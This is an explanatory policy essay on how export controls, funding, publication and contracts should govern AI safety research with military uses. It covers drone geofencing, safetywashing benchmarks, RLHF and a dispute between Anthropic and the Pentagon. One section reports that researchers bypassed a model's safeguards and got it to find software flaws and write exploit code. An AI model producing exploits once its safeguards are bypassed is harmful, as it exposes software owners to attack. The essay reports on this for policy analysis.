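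The panel did allow for a small grey area, in which the government might limit research without classifying it. Research fell into this area only if it met four conditions:

1. The field was developing quickly, and its results soon found applications.
2. It had identifiable military uses.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries that guarded the knowledge equally well.

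Safe reinforcement learning arguably meets the first two conditions today, with China in place of the Soviet Union. It plainly does not meet the last, because researchers in many countries, including China, publish openly on reinforcement learning and its control.

President Ronald Reagan adopted the panel's main conclusion in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if the government needs to keep such research secret, it should classify it. The definition of fundamental research, which Berkeley Lab quotes on its export-control pages, includes both basic and applied research if scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them widely, so research on a safety technique with practical uses can still qualify. The definition excludes proprietary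 research and industrial development, design and production.

The Commerce Department wrote this principle into its regulations as the fundamental research exclusion. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the rules don't cover results that researchers intend and are free to publish. If a team decides to keep a result to itself, the rules apply again. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled information that researchers are given to do the work. A manufacturer that gives a university unpublished data on its drone may therefore need a licence before a foreign student sees the data, even if the university plans to publish everything it learns.

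The State Department's version is narrower and, as quoted by Stony Brook University, covers fundamental research only at accredited American institutions of higher learning. Engineers at a company must rely on a different provision, which leaves information uncontrolled once it is in the public domain.

### Encryption and free speech

The exemption for published research also has some support in the US Constitution. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. The State Department told him that his program was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking.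 In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one.

Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before they had reheard it, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), however, another appeals court also held that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects source code. Encryption still has its own rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), under which published encryption source code falls outside the controls only if it meets extra conditions.

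The panel's reasoning also had limits that matter for machine learning. The judges stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and they objected that the licensing system lacked firm deadlines and adequate court review. Researchers who publish the code that trains a safe controller can make much the same argument as Bernstein. They would have a harder time making it for the trained network, because it consists of numbers that even its makers can't read as an explanation.

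### From a paper to a foreign drone

Suppose a team at an American university develops a better filter for keeping small drones inside a geofence in strong wind, and a foreign air force wants it for its armed drones. The table shows how American law would usually treat each step.

| Step | What the air force gets | Is a licence necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The team posts its paper on arXiv, a public website for research papers | The mathematics and the simulation results | No |
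| The team posts its source code on a public website | Programs for training the controller and running the filter | No |
| One of the engineers privately adapts the filter to the air force's drone | Advice, tuning and training | Yes, from the State Department |
| An American company sells the air force a finished flight-control module | Hardware with the tuned software inside | Yes, from the State or Commerce Department |

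Under the Commerce rules, the team can freely send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before the paper appears if they intend to make it public, because the rules already treat it as published.

Posting something online does not always free it from export controls. In 2020 the Commerce Department made an exception for computer files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun, which stay under control even after someone has posted them (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The exception does not cover written explanations of how guns work. No similar exception covers drone software, but the gun rule shows that officials can restrict a ready-to-use file without restricting papers on the subject.

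At the third step, the engineer is providing a "defense service", which includes helping or training foreigners to develop, modify or use a weapon. She might measure how the drone turns with a missile under each wing and then reset the filter's margins. She would need a licence even if every formula she used were in the paper. UMBC's *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* warns university staff that the rules on such services can cover information that is already public. The University of Mississippi similarly advises its researchers that the exclusions protect research results but not equipment or services.

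If the air force's engineers read the paper and adapt the filter themselves, nobody needs a licence. Export controls can then delay the air force only by the extra time its engineers need without expert help. That could be years for a small force with few specialists, or a few weeks for a large one that already designs its own drones.

The module at the last step may count as a munition partly because of its safety functions. The State Department's munitions list has included flight-control systems for drone swarms, which it describes partly by the drones' ability to avoid colliding with one another. Researchers can freely publish the same collision-avoidance mathematics.

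None of these steps would restrict an American engineer who did the same work for the US Air Force, provided that no foreigner got access to controlled data. Export controls exist to keep technology from other countries, so they can slow the spread of autonomous weapons abroad, but they give officials no reason to stop a researcher from helping the Pentagon field them.

### Papers that the Pentagon pays for

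Researchers can lose the exclusion by accepting limits on publication. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts forbids contractors to release unclassified information about the work without an official's approval. The clause does not apply if the information is already public, or if the Pentagon has agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research. A university with such an agreement can publish its new filter without approval, which a company that develops the same filter under a weapons contract would usually need.

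The Pentagon's own scientists also submit papers for security review before release. Papers from the Air Force Research Laboratory, including some on run-time assurance, commonly carry a notice that the laboratory has approved them for public release. Under the Commerce rules, government scientists keep the exclusion despite this in-house review. A short delay to protect a patent doesn't remove the exclusion either, and neither does a sponsor's check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's confidential data. If a university researcher gives a sponsor the power to block publication for security reasons, the work loses the exclusion until the restriction ends.

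Such a review can remove a dangerous detail without suppressing the method. For example, a reviewer might delete the speed at which a real aircraft's filter takes over but leave the equations. Reviewers also check that a paper is consistent with official policy.

### A Dutch licence for a scientific paper

In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his bird-flu paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence that April. His employer, the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, then challenged the requirement, because it could affect any Dutch scientist who wanted to publish work on a listed virus.

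The European Union's export rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, finding that Fouchier's experiments had a practical aim and that his paper contained information not yet public. An appeals court set the ruling aside in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

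The American exclusion is much wider than the European one because it also covers applied research and manuscripts being sent to journals. Most safety research would probably not meet the European definition because it has a practical aim, such as keeping a drone inside a geofence. This difference has mattered little so far because the European control list includes few general algorithms. If governments added methods for controlling autonomous machines, a European researcher might need permission to submit a paper that an American could post immediately.

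### Intrusion software

The closest precedent for treating protective work differently comes from cybersecurity. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export-control lists, added items related to "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine runs. The members wanted to restrict sales of spyware to repressive governments.

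The new entries covered tools for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover intrusion software itself, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains. The control on technology caused defenders the most trouble. A researcher who reports a flaw often has to show how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation may be the information someone needs to develop intrusion software. If the company that can fix the flaw is abroad, or its security engineer is a foreign citizen, sending the report could be an export.

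BIS proposed American rules in May 2015. It withdrew them after companies and researchers complained that they were too broad and would harm legitimate research and efforts to respond to attacks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Later in 2015, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo contest in which researchers show phone makers flaws in their products, citing the legal difficulty of complying with the new controls in Japan.

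The Wassenaar members narrowed the controls in 2017. Technology for developing intrusion software no longer needs a licence when people exchange it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The American definitions, parts of which DLA Piper (2021) quotes, set out who may receive the information and why:

| Activity | What people may share | With whom | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
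| Vulnerability disclosure | A report or analysis of a flaw | Those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair | To resolve the flaw |
| Cyber incident response | Necessary information about an attack or other incident | Those responsible for dealing with it or coordinating the response | To address the incident |

The exemption depends on this exchange, not on whether a project is described as defensive. A hacker who reports a flaw to the software's maker is exempt, but a university researcher who sells an explanation of the same flaw to a spyware company is not.

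The exemption also covers only information. The tools for creating or commanding intrusion software stay on the list, although BIS added a note excluding products that only provide basic updates and upgrades. A separate licence exception allows many exports of the tools, but with tighter limits for government users in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) points out that the exemption doesn't depend on whether the recipient is a government. A researcher could therefore explain a flaw to a Chinese ministry responsible for repairing the affected network, but might need a licence to send the ministry a tool that exploits it.

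The Wassenaar members took four years to add the exemptions, and in the meantime researchers had to work out whether a control aimed at spyware companies also applied to them. The United States did not issue its own version of the exemptions until October 2021, and BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022) made the final changes the following May.

A direct copy of the exemption would work badly for weapons, because fixing a browser mostly protects the people who use it, while fixing a weapon can put other people in danger. Suppose a researcher discovers that the filter on a foreign army's drone fails in strong wind, and tells the army how to repair it. The exchange would qualify for the exemption, since the army is responsible for the repair and the researcher wants only to resolve the flaw, even though that flaw may have been the last thing keeping the drone out of service.

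### Australia's 2024 law

Australia used to control sensitive technology mainly when someone sent it abroad. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 extended the controls to researchers who share listed technology with foreigners in Australia, much like the American deemed-export rule. It also covers military services that Australians provide to foreigners abroad, and some later transfers between foreign countries. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The law took effect in September 2024, but the new offences did not apply until March 2025.

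The Australian government wanted rules close enough to the American ones to let Australia, Britain and the United States trade military technology more freely under AUKUS, their defence partnership. It exempted many exchanges with Britain, the United States and other countries on an approved list, but not with China. Universities were worried because many of their doctoral students and research staff are foreign.

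After they objected, parliament added an exemption for fundamental research, similar to the American one. It covers basic and applied research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted security restrictions on publication. An Australian laboratory that works openly on drone safety can therefore include a Chinese student. If the same laboratory develops a listed flight-control system in confidence for a defence company, it may need a permit before showing the student the design.

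Australia can also restrict publication itself. Under the 2012 act that the new law amended, people need approval to publish technology from the military part of the control list. They can publish dual-use technology without approval unless the defence minister prohibits it. Control methods for civilian drones would normally be dual-use at most, so researchers wouldn't normally need approval to publish them, but the minister could in principle prohibit a particular paper.

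### Export controls on AI models

Until January 2025, American export controls on AI mostly covered chips. The Biden administration then extended them to the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The rule applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, far more than a drone controller needs.

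The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights. It also exempted the unpublished weights of any model trained with less computing than the most advanced published one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The threshold for everyone else could therefore rise each time a developer published a larger model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)).

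On 12 June 2026 the same administration used export controls against AI models in a new way. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, wherever they lived, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

A piece of safety research prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could do the same. The government's side took the finding much more seriously. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

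Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the underlying technology is "a considerable stretch", partly because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on millions of these answers. Rozenshtein considered the order's legal basis plausible but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

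The order also restricted people doing protective work. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that cutting them off from the models could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. It also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and allowed access for their foreign staff and Anthropic's, Tech Policy Press reports. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

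Officials thus repeated the mistake made with intrusion software, but began to correct it within two weeks instead of four years. The June letter was narrower than the 2017 exemptions, which protect anyone who shares information to fix a flaw. It helped only the organisations and staff it named, so an independent researcher who wanted to study Fable 5's safeguards still had to wait.

The policy that followed may also treat published work differently. In August the administration completed a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release, which the Center for American Progress calls licensing in all but name. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that models with openly published weights will be exempt. A practical reason to treat them differently is that an order to the author can't retrieve a model's weights, or a paper on keeping a drone inside a geofence, after thousands of people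 have downloaded copies. The government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that the company and its partners controlled.

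## Should safety research be governed differently from capability research?

A government could regulate safety research more lightly than capability research, which aims to make a system able to do more. It could also regulate both equally, or regulate safety research more strictly. There is a serious argument for each option. Some critics reject the whole debate because they think the real danger is that armed forces are abandoning safety standards they already have.

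### Easier terms for protective research

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies" (quoted in Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (*Differential technology development*, 2022) suggest that governments use the idea when they fund research and regulate technology, and consider it particularly promising for AI. On this view, governments should give work on geofences for drones funding and freedom that they withhold from work on deadlier drones.

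Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology itself, from defensive ones, which reduce its harm from outside, and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. A geofence is a safety technology, a net that catches drones is a defensive one, and a piloted drone with an unjammable radio link would be a substitute for an autonomous drone. The argument for easier terms is much stronger for the net than for the geofence, because the net protects people from any drone and doesn't help anyone field one. The geofence is part of the weapon, so it may also help the weapon win approval.

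Sandberg expects the approach to work best for protective technologies with direct, easily judged effects, and less well for general-purpose technologies. He also describes how Soviet military censors misjudged the work of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a scientist who studied surfaces that don't reflect radar in the 1960s. The censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. A civilian grants panel could just as easily misjudge an obscure result in control theory.

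People also disagree about what counts as protective. Nielsen's example is the shield against long-range missiles that President Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Many analysts thought the shield, though it looked defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. In Bostrom's own paper, an advance that helps attack and defence equally counts as an advantage if it comes from "countries we identify as responsible". American and Chinese officials could both accept that test, each consider their own country responsible, and fund its weapons.

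### Does openness help defenders?

Many researchers would also publish protective work freely because they think openness helps defenders more than attackers. The argument comes from computer security, where the maker of a program can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. A competent attacker might have found the flaw even if no one had published it.

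*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this reasoning holds. Publication helps defenders most if an effective remedy exists, if it spreads easily, and if attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI often fails the first two conditions, and tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. One of their examples is drone attacks on oil facilities, which had no cheap and effective protection at the time because a drone can come from any direction and hit any part of the site. A paper that made drones more reliable would have given the defenders little they could use.

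They also say a publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. For a paper on geofencing, that might be a medium-sized air force with good engineers and no research laboratory. A militia might be unable to use the paper, and the US Air Force might not need it.

Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse, though they suggest in an appendix that it could extend to careless use. They also leave out the general benefits of open science, so a finding that publication harms security would not be enough to justify secrecy. With autonomous weapons, the defenders are harder even to identify. Civilians near a target can't install a fix, but an independent engineer who has read how a filter works can tell a court or a parliament when it is likely to fail.

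### The same terms for both

Some people would treat safety and capability research alike because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell them apart. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers use to report progress. They collected 26 chatbot models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those results on which the models differed most. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.

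They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that they are reversed, with the most capable model scoring lowest on safety.

| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
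| Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Resisting users' written tricks for getting round safeguards | −31% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another, and the top three safety benchmarks in the table correlated with capability more closely than that. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety research, and report that its model had become safer, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

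The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and were far weaker than today's, so the correlations may have changed since. The study also measured how safety scores change as models become more capable, rather than how capability changes when someone improves safety. Ren and colleagues want researchers to draw the line between safety and capability research by measurement, because arguments about which fields count as safety predicted the results poorly.

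Even a perfect measurement would not settle the question for weapons. If a technique made a drone stay in its assigned area and changed nothing else about it, the technique would count as pure safety research by this standard, but it could still be the reason the drone was approved.

Another reason to govern safety research on the same terms as capability research is that a model that follows instructions well can follow anyone's. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) predicts that armed forces and intelligence agencies will develop their own variants of the techniques used to control how commercial models behave, with far fewer social limits on what the models may do. He is writing mainly about future superhuman AI, but the point also applies to simpler machines. For example, a drone that reliably obeys its commander is safer only for people the commander wants to protect.

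### Stricter terms for safety research

The argument for taking extra care with safety research is that it may remove the last objection to using a dangerous machine. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) compares practical alignment work, which makes AI systems behave as people intend, to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, without which bombs would explode at random and nobody would build them.

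His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing the technique in the mid-2010s, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022 and set off a rush of investment in AI.

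In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still defended his work on RLHF. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that others would increasingly have had their own reasons to develop it. He also expected safety researchers to speed up the field only slightly by accident, because they were a small part of it and weren't trying to speed it up.

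Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to estimate how much RLHF had sped up AI progress. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of this to RLHF. Another commenter pointed out that $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the critic's own estimate of total AI investment, and guessed that human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic answered that the new money went more directly towards human-level AI than most investment did, and might count for three to five times as much.

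They also disagreed about whether RLHF had been necessary. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently used the next-best method and behaved too erratically to be a viable product. Others thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use. These numbers are guesses by people arguing online, but the exchange is useful because the participants tried to estimate the size of the speedup. A technique that "would have happened anyway" can still matter if it arrives two years sooner, but some techniques may speed up a field by only a week.

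ChatGPT is a limited guide to how safety research affects the fielding of weapons. Rude chatbots put off customers, so better behaviour directly increased sales. A weapon needs official approval and a military that wants it, and a lack of safety may not be what is holding up either. Stricter rules for safety research than for capability research could also do harm. If a university needed permission to publish a better geofence but not a better way to find targets, its researchers would have a reason to work on finding targets.

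Nielsen objects that companies already pay for alignment work because it helps them sell products, while too few people work on institutions that could stop dangerous technology from spreading. He doesn't conclude that alignment work should stop. A government that agreed with him could leave safety research alone and spend its own money on inspectors.

### Are the standards themselves slipping?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think that loose talk about "AI safety" is displacing the strict assurance already required of defence systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) explains that in engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. On one common scale, a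 safety function at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level at most 0.01%.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" without this discipline. A company may promise, for example, that its model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying what counts as one or how small the probability must be. They also object to companies choosing the acceptable risk themselves. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

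Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to determine how to evaluate large general-purpose AI models for defence. They say it assessed the models' general capabilities instead of using established military methods, and that the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify each design against requirements for its type. A model could score well on a general exam and still mistranslate an intercepted phone call used to decide whether a house is a target.

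Khlaaf and Myers West show convincingly that the vocabulary has changed, but they don't identify an American weapon that entered service because officials accepted a company's looser standards and that would have failed the old ones. Their criticism is also aimed at general-purpose models, whereas much research on run-time assurance belongs to the engineering tradition they want to preserve.

The AI Now Institute sees a strong case for suspending all military use of AI until rigorous evidence shows the systems are safe enough. Under a moratorium like this, assurance research would be the only way to get an AI weapon into service. Stricter standards would therefore strengthen the claim that safety research helps get weapons fielded, though the weapons that met those standards should also be safer.

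### Four questions to ask instead

All four positions treat "safety research" as one thing, or at least as one side of a line. Other fields have managed without that. Biology reviewers count a medical purpose as a benefit without exempting everything medical, and the export exemption for reporting software flaws depends on what people share, with whom and why. Officials who fund or regulate AI research could similarly ignore the label and ask four questions about each project:

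1. **Whose risk falls?** It could be the crew's, the commander's or that of civilians near the target.
2. **Which approval does the result unlock?** Permission for a test flight matters less than permission to choose targets.
3. **How specific is it to weapons?** A rule on general mathematics burdens every civilian who uses it.
4. **Would the military have built it anyway?** If so, restricting outside researchers achieves little.

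Researchers can easily abuse the last question to excuse publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a paper does less harm if its potential misusers could have made the discovery themselves. But they reject the excuse that another research group would soon have published it, since every group could say the same. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

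The table applies the questions to five kinds of research. The answers are judgements, and some would change with the project.

| Research | Whose risk falls? | Which approval could it unlock? | Specific to weapons? | Built anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function theory | Depends on the limit someone chooses | Test flights and airworthiness | No | Probably |
| Collision avoidance for fighters | Mainly aircrew | Airworthiness | Partly | Yes |
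| Calibrated target recognition | Friendly troops and bystanders, if commanders heed it | Legal review and senior review | The method isn't, but the trained program is | Probably, but perhaps later |
| Tests that expose failures | Anyone the weapon endangers, if officials act on the results | Any of them, but it can also block them | Mostly not | Less likely |
| Steerability of language models | Mainly whoever gives the orders | Adoption of AI by US national-security agencies | No | Yes, by companies |

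Barrier-function theory should be governed like other mathematics. The US Air Force's own laboratory works on it, so restricting university research would barely delay the Pentagon but would hold back delivery robots considerably. Collision avoidance for fighters needs no special rule either, because the US military spent decades developing it to save pilots. An uncrewed version that let armed jets fly close to crewed ones would deserve a new assessment, because it would allow a different kind of flight to be approved.

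Steerability is harder to classify. The president's June 2026 memorandum makes it a condition of using AI for national security, so research on it could affect every military language model. But customers also want models that do what they ask, so companies will pay for this research whatever governments do. Ren and colleagues found that benchmarks of how well models satisfy people tracked capability closely. There is little reason to govern such work more leniently than capability research.

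Research on calibrated target recognition deserves more scrutiny than the other kinds of safety research. A recognition program is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two programs each label 1,000 objects as tanks, and each is right 900 times. The calibrated program reports 90% confidence for each label, and the overconfident one reports 99%. If a commander forbids attacks below 95% confidence, a weapon using the calibrated program attacks none of the objects, while one using the overconfident program attacks all 1,000, including the 100 that aren't tanks.

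A buyer could easily miss the difference. One popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The calibrated program scores

0.9 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90)² = 0.090

and the overconfident one scores about 0.098, which looks almost as good. The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy, and accuracy usually dominates. Ren and colleagues found that across chatbots it had a 96% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone. They recommend the second measure, which in this example is zero for the calibrated program and nine percentage points for the other.

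Correcting the overconfidence would therefore stop 100 wrong attacks. But a calibrated program that also gave higher confidence to clearer images could win approval to choose targets in good weather, when its confidence passed 95%. Choosing targets is the use that critics of autonomous weapons care about most. A funder could reasonably support the general method on ordinary terms and more closely examine a project that uses it to train a program on pictures of tanks.

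### Research that can show a weapon is unfit

Most safety techniques make a machine behave better, so they can only make an honest reviewer more likely to approve it. A test that exposes failures can make approval more or less likely. For example, Collins Aerospace engineers found that Boeing's collision-avoidance network didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance, which gave them a reason not to use that version.

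The effect of a better test depends on what officials would have done without it. Suppose ten drone designs await approval, six sound and four dangerous. A new test passes all the sound designs and fails three of the dangerous ones.

| What officials do without the test | Fielded without the test | Fielded with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every design | None | 7, of which 1 is dangerous |
| Approve every design | 10, of which 4 are dangerous | 7, of which 1 is dangerous |

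The same test speeds up fielding under strict officials and slows it under lax ones. The Pentagon's directive is strict, requiring evidence before approval, but the Pentagon has cut its operational test office and told officials to remove obstacles to speed. The laxer it becomes, the more likely a good test is to keep a bad weapon out of service, provided someone runs the test and officials heed the result. A military in a hurry also has less reason to develop such tests itself, so outside researchers can make more difference by developing them than by developing a better filter.

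That is a good argument for giving this kind of research better terms than capability research, including funding and access to systems. It isn't a good argument for publishing every detail. An enemy could use a list of a drone's failures to defeat it, and the drone's maker could train the next version to pass the listed tests without fixing the underlying weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a program that writes fake news and can also help detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter out articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing their method and withholding some test cases from the weapon's maker.

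## At what point can rules take hold: funding, publication, contract or weapon?

Officials could examine a piece of safety research when someone funds it, when researchers publish it, when a company sells a product that uses it, or when an armed force puts it in a weapon. Rules on funding and publication mostly affect civilian researchers and have little effect on work inside the military. A contract can bind the military only while the supplier has something the military can't easily get elsewhere. Rules on the weapon cover everything that goes into it and barely restrict civilian research, but the government that wants the weapon has to accept and enforce them.

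| Where the rule acts | Example | Who enforces it | Does it reach the military's own work? | Cost to civilian safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The European Union's civil-only research grants | The funder | No | Lost money for work that also has civilian uses |
| Publication | Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models | The author, journal or developer | No | High if useful methods stay secret, low for a licence |
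| Contract | Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude | The supplier, if necessary in court | Only where the military uses that product | Little for research, but suppliers may become less candid |
| Weapon | The Pentagon's senior review | The government that owns the weapon | Yes | Very little |

### Funding

Horizon Europe, the research programme the European Union launched in 2021, limits its grants to projects that focus exclusively on civil applications. The European Commission can therefore turn away a team that wants to fit a geofence to an armed drone, but it can't stop an air force from reading what another team publishes about a geofence for delivery drones.

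Researchers can also pressure an institute that takes military money. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They called off the boycott after KAIST's president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The promise still left the university free to develop techniques that such weapons would need, and KAIST said the centre would work on subjects such as unmanned navigation.

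If American academics refused Pentagon money, the Air Force Research Laboratory would lose some good collaborators but could continue its own work on run-time assurance. The universities would lose more than the laboratory. Carnegie Mellon, for example, depends heavily on Pentagon money, and a general refusal would end many projects there that have nothing to do with weapons, including some that make civilian machines safer.

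### Publication

In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Brenneis argues that reviewers should consider misuse early in an AI project, because the technology is hard to govern later. He recommends checklists and self-governance by researchers, and wants research ethics committees to assess AI projects much as they assess medical ones. These committees mostly protect the people who take part in a study. A study of a simulated drone has no human participants, so a committee would need a wider remit, and members who understand control theory, to usefully assess a barrier function.

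Some AI conferences already review the ethics of submitted papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work, and it can send a worrying paper to ethics reviewers. But authors can post a rejected paper online the same day, and military laboratories that don't want to publish their work don't go through this review.

A developer can also release its work in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce disinformation. It published larger versions over the following months and, after watching for misuse, the full model that November. Staged release suits a trained model because a small version is less useful than a large one, and few people at the time could build their own. It does not work well for a mathematical method such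 as a safety filter, because anyone who has the equations can use all of it immediately.

Other developers publish everything but forbid some uses in the licence. Meta's licence for Llama, a family of language models that anyone can download, ruled out military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop it. A few days later the company announced an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

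A licence on safety software would be even weaker. Copyright protects code but not the mathematics behind it, so an army's engineers could read the paper and write their own version of the filter. Careful civilian companies are the most likely to obey the licence, and they might avoid a good safety tool because their lawyers can't tell whether a sale to the coastguard would break its terms.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

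American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with these limits in place, but that autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

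The limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic had no technical means of preventing a forbidden use, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable" but it had three days to accept the new term. He said the Pentagon would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

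Two days later, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's most advanced AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make AI more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

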